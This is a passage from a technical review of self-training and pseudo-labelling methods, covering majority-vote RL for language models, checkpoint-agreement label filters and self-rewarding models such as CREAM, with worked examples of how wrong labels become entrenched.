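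Those errors are also harder to reverse. At the start, one round of training on the correct label would have made the right answer the most likely one. After three rounds of training on the wrong label, it takes four. In practice it may take longer, because many reinforcement learning methods score each answer relative to the others in its group and provide no training signal when all of them get the same reward. With the right answer at 4%, more than half of all groups of 16 samples contain no right answer, so even a perfect grader would give every sample in those groups the same reward.

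The example depends on moving the reference forward each round. If the penalty always measures distance from the original model and keeps the same strength, the majority answer rises to 77% in the first round and stays there. *SIMIT* (2026), on vision-language models that train themselves at test time, derives this result and notes that a wrong majority makes the correct answer less probable than it was at the start. A fixed reference limits the damage from wrong majorities and the gain from right ones equally.

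A small sample will sometimes favour the right answer even when the model does not, but *Co-RL* (2026) proves that these lucky votes don't help on average. With three samples and a right answer that has a probability of 45%, unanimous groups cause no update. The right answer wins two to one 33% of the time and loses two to one 41% of the time, so the average update lowers its probability. The same is true for any odd number of samples from three up and any starting probability below one half, and the right answer's probability falls towards zero.

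That proof averages over many small updates. With large updates, chance in an early round can decide the outcome. In the 55% example, a vote among 15 samples picks the less likely answer 35% of the time. When that happens, one full update raises that answer's probability from 45% to 69%, so it becomes the most likely answer. If it is wrong, an error that came from *V* in the first round has become *B* in the second, and more sampling can no longer remove it.

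He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the analysis beyond voting to rewards based on the model's confidence in its own output. All of these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, and they work only when its initial confidence correlates with correctness. Their analysis does not cover self-rewarding judges like Yuan and colleagues'. The parallel with such judges seems close when a judge repeatedly rules on the same pairs of answers, but looser for M1 and M2, which judged different pairs.

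### When wrong labels cancel out

The odds example treats each question separately, but real models use the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this changes the conclusion. Training adds up the gradients (the weight changes computed from each question) over a batch of questions and applies the total. In batches of 64 or more questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient. A wrong label therefore barely affects the model's output on its own question, and the effect of wrong labels depends on whether those in a batch push the weights in a common direction.

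They split the majority-vote update into a part that points the same way as the update from true labels and a part at right angles to it. The first part only changes the size of the step. The second misdirects it. If the individual errors are about as large as the individual true gradients, the length *R* of the misdirected part, relative to the true update, follows

R² = ε(1 + (εn − 1)cₑ) / (1 + (n − 1)c)

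Here *n* is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share whose majority answer is wrong. The term *c* measures how closely the true gradients from different questions align, and *cₑ* measures the same for the errors.

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and *c* is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors have nothing in common, *cₑ* is zero, and *R* is 0.22 for a batch of 256 questions, 0.12 for 1,024 and almost zero for very large batches. If the errors are as closely aligned as the true gradients, *R* is 0.35 for 256 questions and 0.32 for 1,024, and it never falls below 0.30, because errors with a common direction add up across a batch as the true gradients do, while unrelated errors partly cancel.

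In tests on five language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the errors from majority voting on mathematics problems were about as unrelated as those from random rewards. The batch update still increased the expected share of right answers on 82% of 76 questions with a wrong majority. Majorities on held-out problems also changed from wrong to right about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. None of this could happen if the answers to each question evolved separately, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof.

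The kind of error mattered much more than the number. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share systematically, by targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. A judge that generally prefers long answers also makes systematic errors, so the tolerance for random flips is little reassurance about preference labels. A learned reward model also did measurably worse than the true labels.

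The evidence doesn't cover the questions where entrenchment would be worst. The comparison had to exclude questions whose 16 sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because true labels produce no update on them. This left 164 of the 256 questions in the main batch. When all the answers are wrong, majority voting can still reward one wrong answer over the others. The match between the updates from majority voting and true labels held at every checkpoint examined, but over a whole run, training on true labels still led to better majority answers on held-out problems. Wilson and colleagues expect self-training to fail where many errors come from a common misconception, or where the model returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate.

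### Soft labels and small steps

In some settings, self-training makes a classifier nearly as good as if people had labelled all the data. Takashi Takahashi analyses one such setting in *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers*, a 2022 paper that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in revised form in August 2026.

The data form two round clouds, one for each class, and the classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Each round of self-training uses a fresh batch of unlabelled points. The labels can be hard ("class 1" or "class 0") or soft (a probability such as 0.7). When the classes are equally common and there are many rounds, the final classifier is almost as accurate as one trained on the same amount of data with true labels.

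The best training method depends on the number of rounds. With only a few, it helps to keep the most confident labels, make them nearly hard and change the model a lot each time. With many rounds, soft labels and small changes work better. Takahashi controls the size of the change through regularisation, a penalty on large weights. To leading order, the useful signal in each round is proportional to the penalty, and the noise is proportional to its square. Halving the penalty and doubling the number of rounds therefore preserves the total signal and halves the total noise.

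Progress follows a familiar curve. Let *M* be the squared cosine of the angle between the direction in which the classifier separates the points and the best possible direction, so that *M* = 1 is perfect. With small steps,

dM/dt = C·M(1 − M)

where *C* is positive if each round adds some signal. For a squared-error loss, *C* is constant and the odds *M*/(1 − *M*) grow by a factor of *e* in each fixed interval of training. From 0.25, *M* rises to 0.48, 0.71 and 0.87. The odds of the majority answer grew in the same way in the earlier example. There, the growing quantity was the probability of whatever answer the model already favoured. Here it is alignment with the truth, because the gap between the two clouds is, by assumption, also the boundary between the true classes.

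Even this setting requires a first classifier that is better than chance. *M* is a square, so it is the same whether the alignment is positive or negative, and in the solution for squared error the sign of the alignment never changes. A first classifier slightly worse than chance would end up with the best possible boundary but with the two labels swapped.

Agreement between versions is also uninformative here, but for the opposite reason from the previous case. When steps are small, successive versions give nearly identical labels in every round even though the classifier keeps improving. With soft labels and no penalty, the new model can copy the old one, much as in classic self-training without a confidence threshold.

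Classes of unequal size cause a different failure. The penalty shrinks the weights that respond to the input but not the constant term that favours one class. If training continues long enough, the constant can dominate and the classifier gives every point the same label, so all later versions would agree. Takahashi proposes moving gradually from soft to hard labels and freezing the constant at its value in the first, human-trained classifier. Together, these remedies brought accuracy close to that of training on true labels, even when one class made up only 20% of the data.

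These results come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that includes a step nobody has made rigorous, so the paper calls most of them predictions rather than theorems. They matched simulations well. They also require each batch to be fresh and large enough. With squared error, a batch must contain more points than the data have dimensions. The paper cites Frei and colleagues (2022), who proved for a similar problem with balanced classes that self-training can come within any chosen error ε of the best possible classifier if the number of unlabelled points grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by ε².

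Developers can meet some of these conditions by using fresh questions, large batches, soft labels and small updates. But they need the true answers to check whether the first model is better than chance on each kind of question and whether its mistakes share a cause. Wilson and colleagues could measure how far the errors cancelled only because they had reference answers to the mathematics problems.

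## Filtering labels by agreement between checkpoints in classifiers

Developers without reference answers can have several checkpoints from a classifier's training run label the same item, and keep the pseudo-label only if the checkpoints agree. This filter works to the extent that wrong labels change from one checkpoint to the next while correct labels stay the same.

### Averages, stable masks and pooled rounds

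Temporal ensembling, an early form of this approach that Samuli Laine and Timo Aila published in 2017, averages predictions instead of discarding labels. The network learns from a running average of its own predictions over past epochs (passes through the training data), so a single bad prediction has little effect. *SPARSE Data, Rich Results* (2025) describes a later method that also blends current and past predictions, then assigns pseudo-labels only to the most confident items, such as the top 20%.

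Yang, Zhuo and colleagues (2021), in *ST++*, ranked whole images by stability for segmentation, a task in which a model labels every pixel to produce a mask for each image. They trained a model on human-labelled images and saved checkpoints one third and two thirds of the way through training and at the end. Each checkpoint produced a mask for every unlabelled image. An image's stability score is the sum of the overlaps between its earlier masks and its final one. They retrained on the most stable half of the images, used the new model to relabel the rest, and trained again on everything.

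The researchers measured overlap with mean IoU, which divides the area two masks share by the area they cover together and averages the result over the classes. Against the true masks, the stable half scored more than 15 points higher than the unstable half, so stability picked out the better labels. The benefit to the final model was smaller. With 662 labelled images, it scored 72.6 when the researchers selected images by stability, 71.3 when they split the images at random and 71.6 when they used all the images at once. With 1,323 labelled images, the scores were 74.4, 73.9 and 73.3.

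All three checkpoints were trained on human labels, so none had learned from another's pseudo-labels. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that a label is correct than agreement between M1 and M2, although checkpoints from one run can still share mistakes.

For text, *AcTune* (2021) pools each item's predictions over successive rounds of self-training. On a set of news articles, this raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels by around 1%, especially in later rounds. Schröder and Heyer (2024), in *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning*, object that AcTune used 500 or 1,000 extra labelled examples to choose its best model, which is unrealistic where labels are scarce. They also describe VERIPS, an image method that keeps a label only if the current model agrees with a model trained without pseudo-labels. Like the checkpoints in ST++, that second model can't have copied the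 label.

In *Inconsistency Masks*, Vorndran and Roeck (2024) use two or more "teachers", which can be separate models or checkpoints, to label each pixel. Wherever any of them disagree, the method removes the label and blacks out that part of the image. Vorndran and Roeck mostly used two teachers because larger groups brought no significant gain. They found this filter substantially more effective than training on the teachers' majority vote.

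### Why wrong labels can be unstable

Suppose someone takes a correctly labelled set of photographs, changes a fifth of the labels at random, and trains a network on the result. Most pictures of cats still have the label "cat", and they have features in common, so their gradients add up. The few cats labelled "truck" don't look like trucks, so the network can fit them only by memorising each picture. It learns the general pattern first and predicts "cat" even for the mislabelled cats, then later memorises their "truck" labels. Its prediction therefore changes on the mislabelled pictures and stays the same on most others.

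*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a small convolutional network learns in two stages when some training labels are wrong. Each artificial example contains a signal that depends on its true class and noise unique to that example. In the first stage, the network fits every correctly labelled example and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. In the second, it memorises the noise in some of the mislabelled examples and performs worse on new data. The proof requires that labels flip at random with a probability below one half.

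*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proved that even a linear model first learns from the correct labels and later memorises the wrong ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) found the same pattern with real human errors in CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by crowd workers. Early in training, correct and wrong labels produce gradients of similar size, so the correct labels dominate the model's updates if they are in the majority.

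Networks don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones, however. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around after reaching a fixed number. They gave some of the sums random wrong answers and computed each update from the whole training set rather than a small batch. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly before the right ones. A three-layer network did the same on handwritten digits. Whether wrong labels look unstable therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

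### Eight unchanged epochs

Shao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *TecoPrompt*, use stability to correct labels rather than discard them. Their method adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a new classification task. CLIP's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small set of vectors that accompany the class names. The training set has 16 labelled images per class, and in most of the experiments the researchers had deliberately changed some of the labels. Each epoch works as follows:

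1. The method compares every image with every class description and assigns all the images to classes jointly, with the constraint that each class receives an equal share. This gives each image a candidate label and a confidence score.
2. It compares the candidate with those from the previous epochs in a window of *K* epochs. The default is *K* = 8, and no label changes before the first full window.
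3. If the candidate has stayed the same throughout the window, differs from the given label and has kept its confidence above a threshold, it replaces the given label.
4. Training continues on the revised labels, with a loss function that limits the damage from doubtful ones.

On a set of pet photographs with half the labels wrong, the method rewrote 234 labels. Of these, 222 (95%) were correct, repairing three quarters of the 296 wrong labels. Six of the other rewrites replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and six replaced one wrong label with another. The mistakes were mainly between breeds that look alike, such as a Bengal cat relabeled as an Egyptian Mau. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such similarity can produce candidates that are stable but wrong.

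The classifier's accuracy also improved. When the researchers moved half of each class's labels to one particular wrong class, accuracy on the pet photographs was 84.3%, compared with 77.5% for the best earlier method they tested. On food photographs with naturally occurring errors from the web, the gain was smaller, from 76.5% to 78.7%.

The stability requirement was essential. The table gives accuracy on the pet photographs with random wrong labels.

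| Window | Average over four noise levels | With 70% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting or smoothing of confidence | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| 1 epoch | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| 4 epochs | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| 8 epochs | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| 16 epochs | 86.5% | 84.7% |

With a window of one epoch, which doesn't test stability, rewriting did more harm than good on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the decline at 16 epochs to missed corrections, because longer windows made the rewrites more accurate.

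The source of the candidates matters. In the hardest test, three quarters of each class's labels were flipped to the same wrong class, so a model that knew only those labels would learn the wrong name for most images. TecoPrompt still reached 75.3% on the pet photographs. Most of the information about which name was right must therefore have come from CLIP's earlier training on images and text, which the flipped labels did not influence. In ordinary self-training, by contrast, the model that made the mistakes also supplies the candidates.

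### What the theorem takes for granted

Shao and colleagues state that a long enough window makes the probability of a correct rewrite "arbitrarily high". The full proof gives a more limited guarantee:

P(right | rewritten) ≥ (1 − ε*) × G(K)

*G*(*K*) is a lower limit on the share of rewrites that fall in a target group of images with a wrong given label and a candidate that rarely changes. This share approaches 1 as the window grows, because the researchers assume that long unchanged runs of a candidate that contradicts the given label become exponentially rarer in every other group than in this one. The other term, ε*, is the error rate they allow for stable candidates within the target group. They assume its value, which doesn't depend on the window's length. If ε* is 10%, the guarantee never exceeds 90%.

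The theorem thus shows that a longer window removes unstable candidates. That the stable ones are mostly right is a premise.

Suppose 80% of a classifier's labels are right, and that from one epoch to the next, each right label has a 5% chance of changing and each wrong label has a 30% chance. Five epochs give each label four chances to change, so 0.95⁴ = 81% of the right labels and 0.7⁴ = 24% of the wrong ones stay the same throughout. Of the labels that stay the same, 93% are right.

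Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong labels never change. The figure falls to 88%, and a longer window can make it worse.

| Window | Right, if every wrong label can change | Right, if a quarter of wrong labels never change | Labels kept in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 epochs | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| 9 epochs | 98% | 90% | 59% |
| 21 epochs | 99.9% | 85% | 34% |
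| 31 epochs | >99.9% | 77% | 22% |

As the window grows, the filter removes more of the correct labels but none of the permanent errors. In the notation used earlier, *r* falls towards zero but *q* can't fall below 0.25. Once the window is longer than 28 epochs, *r* is smaller than *q*, and the surviving labels are less accurate than the unfiltered ones. In both cases, someone who could see only the labels would find that a stricter filter keeps fewer of them.

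The TecoPrompt experiments don't show this decline in the accuracy of the rewrites. That makes sense if few of the candidates were permanently wrong, but we can't infer much from it about a model whose own errors are stable.

### Votes from past versions

*Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees* (Joo and Klabjan, 2024) studies a setting closer to ordinary self-training. A classifier trained on one kind of data has to adapt to another kind, such as corrupted images, without being given labels for it. The classifier labels the new data itself, trains on those labels and repeats.

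Their method keeps a running vote for each item. A version's vote counts only if its confidence on that item exceeds a moving average of the model's confidence. The next version then trains on a blend of the current pseudo-label and the vote. The method stores only the running totals, so it needs no extra passes through the network. Each counted vote has equal weight. Weighting votes by confidence would let later versions dominate, since self-training tends to make a model more confident whether or not it improves.

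The method improved the results of self-training by 8% when the data came from a different domain and by 16% on corrupted images. Joo and Klabjan also give a guarantee. For one item, let *Q* be the number of votes that count and *p* their average probability of being right. If *p* is above one half, then

P(vote is wrong) ≤ exp(−(Q/2)(2p − 1 − ln 2p))

With *p* = 0.8, the limit is 52% for 10 votes, 3.9% for 50 and 0.15% for 100. In the experiments, the vote became more accurate as confident predictions accumulated. It improved less steadily when it included every prediction regardless of confidence, so repetition alone was a weaker signal.

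The guarantee requires that, among confident predictions, whether one version is right is independent of whether earlier versions were right. Self-training makes this hard to satisfy. If every version repeats the first one's answer, 100 votes contain no more information than one. The condition on *p* must also hold for each item, so the guarantee does not cover items on which most of the confident versions are wrong.

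A second theorem, for linear models, limits how far the model can be from the best possible one after a round of training. The limit is the sum of three terms. The first comes from the starting model's distance from the best one and shrinks with training, the second grows with the share of current pseudo-labels that are wrong, and the third reflects the randomness of training on small batches. Within a round, the vote can reduce only the third term. It doesn't reduce the term for wrong pseudo-labels, much as drawing more samples reduced *V* but not *B*.

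### Outside noise and the model's own mistakes

Much of the evidence for stability filters comes from label errors introduced from outside the model, often by an experimenter who flipped labels at random. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain why a model's own mistakes are different in *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels*.

Researchers who study human labelling errors usually assume that, for any item, the right label is more likely than any particular wrong one. Repeated labelling by different people would then tend to reveal the right label. Yi and colleagues prove that this assumption fails when a model labels data unlike its training data. For some items, the probability of a wrong label approaches 1. They also prove that many standard methods for learning from noisy labels, which depend on the assumption, will reproduce the wrong label on most of those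 items. In experiments, adding these methods to self-training helped only marginally.

Mistakes of this kind also cluster among similar images. On a benchmark for adapting models from synthetic to real images, Yi and colleagues looked at the pseudo-labels of each image's nearest neighbours. In every class, a large proportion of the neighbours had labels that differed from the image's true class, some with confidence above 0.75. The label of a randomly mislabelled cat conflicts with those of the other cats in the training set, but if the model has labelled a whole group of similar cats "dog", their labels agree with one another, and a new version can learn "dog" as a general pattern for the group.

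Early training still helps to some extent. Yi and colleagues prove that, if no more than half the labels are wrong and the true classes form tight clusters, a linear classifier goes through a stage when it classifies most of the mislabelled items correctly. They therefore penalised departures from the model's earlier predictions, which improved existing methods on four benchmarks. But networks memorise their own mistakes much faster than errors from other sources. If a filter compares only checkpoints saved after that has happened, they may all give the same wrong label.

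### A different model as the checker

Feng and colleagues go further, arguing that a model "cannot possibly correct itself" except by ignoring labels it is unsure of, and that a different model is less likely to make the same confident mistakes. In their method, Dynamic Mutual Training, two models start from different pretraining or learn from different samples of the human labels. Model A labels the images and model B trains on those labels, then they swap roles.

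Disagreement determines how much each label counts. In the main segmentation experiments, the weight of A's label is the probability B gives it, raised to the fifth power. A probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.59, and 0.5 gives 0.03. If B predicts a different label with more confidence than A had in its own, the weight is zero.

The researchers also tested training a single model on labels from its own previous version, with the same weighting. The scores are mean IoU on one random selection of labelled images at each size.

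| Training method | 1/20 of images labelled | 1/50 of images labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 61.9 | 56.3 |
| Self-training in rounds, without the weighting | 65.1 | 62.3 |
| One model, weighted by agreement with its previous self | 69.4 | 66.5 |
| Two different models, weighted by agreement with each other | 70.2 | 68.4 |

These results support a weaker claim than the one Feng and colleagues make. Weighting labels by agreement with the model's previous version added more than four points in both columns, and using a different model instead added another 0.7 and 1.9 points. The scores don't measure how many mistakes either check caught, so some of the four points may have come from giving less weight to uncertain labels in general.

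Feng and colleagues attribute the single model's success to how quickly it changes. A high learning rate and heavy distortion of the training images make it differ enough from its previous version for disagreement between the two to be informative. The second model helped most where human labels were scarcest, but it doubled the computation.

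## Self-rewarding training that weights labels by agreement between iterations

The single model in Feng and colleagues' experiment gave less weight to image labels that conflicted with its previous version's predictions. CREAM, which Wang and colleagues first posted in 2024, uses the previous version similarly for preference labels and has become the standard example of treating agreement between iterations as a sign of reliable labels. It builds on self-rewarding language models, whose performance depends on how well the model can initially evaluate responses.

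### How much the judge owes to people

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, most of the model's ability to judge answers came from human data. After training on human-written answers alone, their Llama 2 70B model ranked 65.1% of answer pairs as people did. Adding 1,630 grading examples to the training data raised this to 78.7%. The researchers had kept only examples in which the model's scores matched human rankings, so these examples taught human preferences fairly directly. Two rounds of self-rewarding training then added three percentage points.

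The researchers also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare the checkpoints' answers.

The answers did improve. GPT-4 preferred M2's answer to M1's on 55.5% of test prompts and M1's on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. But from M1 to M3, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions. Yuan and colleagues had expected little progress on such tests, since their training prompts didn't resemble them.

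Smaller models are worse at judging answers, and Wang and colleagues worked mainly with versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 that have about 7 billion parameters. When their Llama-3 model graded answers by following written instructions, as Yuan and colleagues' model did, its average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 80.2% to 77.2% over two rounds of training. They therefore took the scores from the model's probabilities instead.

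### From two rankings to one weight

CREAM scores an answer by subtracting its log probability under the initial model, M0, from its log probability under the current model. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely. DPO already treats this difference as a reward, up to a constant factor, so the model needs no grading instructions.

M1 is M0 after further training on about 3,400 human-written examples. Each later round works as follows:

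1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt and ranks them by score.
2. The previous version scores and ranks the same five answers.
3. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are, compares the two rankings for each prompt.
4. The method converts each tau to a number between 0 and 1 and averages these over all the prompts. The average is the consistency rate, *C*.
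5. The current model's highest- and lowest-ranked answers form a preference pair. DPO trains on the pair in that order with weight *C*, and in the reverse order with weight 1 − *C*.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of answers and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose the current model ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E and the previous version ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten pairs of answers, the rankings disagree on two (A and B, D and E) and agree on eight. So τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and the consistency rate for this prompt is (τ + 1)/2 = 0.8. This rate is the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order, so *C* measures agreement between versions. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give 0.5 on average, and opposite rankings give 0.

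The model then trains on the pair "A beats E", on which both versions agree. The two disagreements that lowered the agreement rate concern pairs that training never uses.

*C* is an average over the whole dataset, so every preference pair in a round gets the same weight, whether or not the two versions agree about it. CREAM can therefore reduce the model's confidence in all of its labels at once, but it can't pick out the bad ones.

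### A limit on confidence

Let *P* be the probability that the model, through its scores, assigns to the preferred order of a pair. Plain DPO minimises −log *P*, which keeps falling as *P* approaches 1, so the model can always reduce its loss by becoming more certain. CREAM minimises

−C log P − (1 − C) log(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when *P* = *C*. If *C* is 0.8, training moves a model that is 60% sure up towards 80% and one that is 95% sure down towards 80%. If the model starts undecided (*P* = 0.5), the initial gradient is τ times as large as in plain DPO, or 0.6 times in this example.

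Machine learning researchers call this label smoothing. It limits the damage from wrong labels regardless of how *C* is set, so a good result for CREAM doesn't by itself show that agreement between iterations was informative.

Wang and colleagues derive the two weights from a penalty on confident preferences. The preferred order gets weight (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, so its weight is always between 0.5 and 1. The measured *C* can fall below 0.5, and in an appendix they report an average of 0.39 for CREAM's first round with Llama-3. At that value the reverse order gets the larger weight, and training moves the model away from its own rankings.

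They consider a weight of 0.39 acceptable. Their main results give 0.73 for what appears to be the same comparison, so it's unclear which weight they used. The way the method scores answers could explain the lower figure. In the first round the previous version is M0, and subtracting M0's log-probability from itself would score every answer zero, so the method uses M0's log-probability alone. M1's score subtracts that same quantity, so the answers M0 ranks highest start at a disadvantage in M1's ranking.

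Llama-3's accuracy rose from 80.24% to 81.72% in that round. If the weight was 0.39, the model was trained mildly against its own preferences, so trust in consistent labels can't explain the gain.

### Softening or agreement?

The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks, which cover science, everyday knowledge, social reasoning and school mathematics. The self-rewarding prompts included questions from the benchmarks' training sets, without the answers. All rows except the first are for M3.

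| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding (M1) | 80.24% | 49.35% |
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.71% | 40.08% |
| Plain self-rewarding with a penalty on separating the two answers | 81.81% | 48.08% |
| CREAM with a hand-set constant instead of the measured *C* | 81.29% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 83.37% | 50.51% |
| Labels from an external reward model | 82.12% | 59.35% |

Plain self-rewarding made Llama-2 much worse, and CREAM avoided this. CREAM scored 10.4 points higher than plain self-rewarding, and the hand-set constant scored 9.9 points higher, so most of CREAM's gain came from softening the labels and little from measuring agreement. CREAM also improved Llama-2 only slightly, with M3 scoring 1.2 points higher than M1. Labels from the external reward model, which the researchers improved further with the benchmarks' own answers, raised Llama-2's score by ten points.

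CREAM's result on Llama-3 isn't evidence that the labels on which versions agreed were right, even though the constant accounted for only 0.6 of its 2.7 points. *C* is also constant within each round, so setting the same values by hand would have produced the same training procedure. Measuring agreement does have a practical advantage, because it led to a better setting than Wang and colleagues' coarse search, which tried constants from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2.

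A more direct test is to give each prompt its own consistency rate, which should improve results if agreement identifies good labels. Instead, M3 averaged 82.24%, compared with 83.37% using a single dataset-wide rate. Wang and colleagues explain that the dataset-wide rate has less random error. That seems fair, since five answers give only a rough estimate for any one prompt, but the experiment still provides no evidence that agreement on a particular prompt helps in judging its label.

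They also tried fully trusting the labels for high-agreement prompts and softening only the rest. M3 scored higher as they raised the agreement threshold for full trust, which left more labels softened. It scored 81.34% with a threshold of 0.1, 82.27% with 0.5, and 83.38% with 0.9, the last within 0.01 points of CREAM's score.

Softening the labels with CREAM's weighting also helped with the poor judge that graded by written instructions. It raised M3's score from 77.17% to 80.59%, slightly above M1's. With the usual scores, shrinking the DPO loss to a quarter of its size, which works much like lowering the learning rate, gave 81.32%. This helped less than CREAM, perhaps because it slows the growth of the model's confidence but doesn't cap it.

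### Agreement that training produces

Wang and colleagues also present higher consistency as a result in its own right. Between M1 and M2, the rate was 0.39 for plain self-rewarding and 0.73 for CREAM. Between M2 and M3, it was 0.46 and 0.92. Successive plain versions agreed less often than two random rankings would, so their labels were a poor guide to what the next version would prefer.

CREAM's 0.92 is harder to interpret because agreement is supposed to evaluate the same training that raises it. Softer labels change the model less in each round, and a model that changes less agrees more with its previous version. If the learning rate were zero, *C* would be 1, but the labels would be no better. Wang and colleagues argue that *C* will rarely approach zero because each version learns from its predecessor's labels and tends to behave like it. This inheritance would keep agreement high for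 wrong labels as well as right ones.

The CREAM paper also tests the rankings against known answers, on a public benchmark for reward models and on preference pairs from its own tasks. CREAM was more accurate than plain self-rewarding on both, so it did improve the judge, but accuracy never exceeded about 70%.

Agreement of 92% is compatible with that. In the earlier example, two versions that were each right about 70% of the time agreed on 93.5% of items, yet only 71% of the labels they shared were right. CREAM's published agreement and accuracy figures come from different sets of pairs, so the example is not an estimate of the method's error rate.

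Longer training gives a similar picture. These are the appendix figures for Llama-3, with benchmark accuracy after each round.

| Round | Average *C* | CREAM | Plain self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M2 | 0.39 | 81.72% | 80.99% |
| M2 to M3 | 0.92 | 83.37% | 80.71% |
| M3 to M4 | 0.87 | 83.65% | 79.32% |
| M4 to M5 | 0.89 | 83.08% | 75.55% |
| M5 to M6 | 0.81 | 82.73% | 68.59% |

CREAM's most impressive result was preventing a collapse. But agreement did not reliably indicate progress, since it rose slightly from M4 to M5 while accuracy fell. In the second round, 95% of prompts had a consistency rate of at least 0.8, so there were few differences between prompts for any filter to use.

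Because agreement sets the weight, CREAM turns back into plain self-rewarding as *C* approaches 1. This makes its protection weakest when successive versions agree almost completely, even if they agree on the same mistakes.

### A second opinion from outside

Wang and colleagues also ran one round of training with the external reward model as the second ranker, in place of the previous version, M0. With Llama-2, average accuracy after the round was 50.2% with the external ranker and 48.8% with M0. With Llama-3, the results were almost the same, at 81.6% and 81.7%. The researchers suggest that Llama-3 was well enough aligned at the start for its earlier version to serve as a reasonable check.

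That may be right, but the external model's rankings affected only *C* in this test, and the trained model still chose every label. When the external model chose the labels instead, Llama-2 scored 58.9% after the same round and Llama-3 scored 83.1%. An accurate second judge's disagreements show which labels are wrong, and averaging them into one number loses most of that information.

### Close calls and clear mistakes

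The case for CREAM rests on near-ties, the close calls whose labels should keep flipping between versions while clear preferences settle.

In Wang and colleagues' account, a preference that doesn't oscillate may settle near 0 or 1, but nothing in the account ensures that it settles on the correct side.

There is also evidence that near-ties become common in CREAM's training data, even though each pair consists of the best and worst of five answers. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from CREAM's, had GPT-4o mini score the winning and losing answers from successive rounds of plain self-rewarding. The gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, because training improved the losing answers along with the winning ones.

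Their remedy uses other versions of the model to supply answers rather than to check labels. For each prompt, the initial and current models each write seven answers. The current model scores all of them, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the loser. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If one of them beats the current model's best, it becomes the winner.

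With Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o rated the resulting model's answers above GPT-4's on 29.4% of prompts, compared with 19.7% for plain self-rewarding with similar compute. Most of this gain remained when the researchers left out the future model and kept only the old losing answers. However, the current model still does all the judging, and using an external judge with 13 billion parameters improved both methods considerably, so wider gaps between answers didn't make up for a weak judge.

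### Convergence to what?

Wang and colleagues prove that their basic training procedure converges. It alternates between two steps. The first keeps the model fixed and chooses the labels that give the lowest loss, which are always the labels the model already prefers. The second keeps the labels fixed and adjusts the model to lower the loss. Neither step can raise the loss, and it can't fall below zero, so the loss must approach a limit.

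This argument does not use true preferences. If the model preferred the worse answer in every pair, the first step would label every pair wrongly, the second would strengthen those wrong preferences, and the loss would still converge. The theorem also covers the procedure without the consistency weight, and its proof does not account for each new model writing new answers.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a more detailed guarantee for a simplified version of self-rewarding, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. They measure the model's initial uncertainty with a "policy condition number":

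κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely answer)

If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 25% on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, κ is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. If that probability is 100% on every prompt, κ is 1.

One round of training can provably fail when κ is large compared with the number of examples, but over many rounds the effect of κ's starting value fades exponentially. The share of prompts on which the model remains unsure of its favourite answer then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples per round. The result assumes, among other things, that the favourite always keeps a clear lead over the runner-up.

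Fu and colleagues describe this as a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases. But their theorem defines the "optimal" answer as the one to which the model itself assigns the highest probability, and they note that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Training therefore reduces the initial model's uncertainty but can leave its mistakes in place.

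In their setting, the ideal update raises each answer's probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the power is 2 and three possible answers start at 40%, 35% and 25%, they reach 73%, 25% and 2% after three rounds. The first answer is still the most likely, and if the second was correct, the model is now less likely to choose it. Zhang and colleagues' result for majority voting was similar.

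### Two judges inside one model

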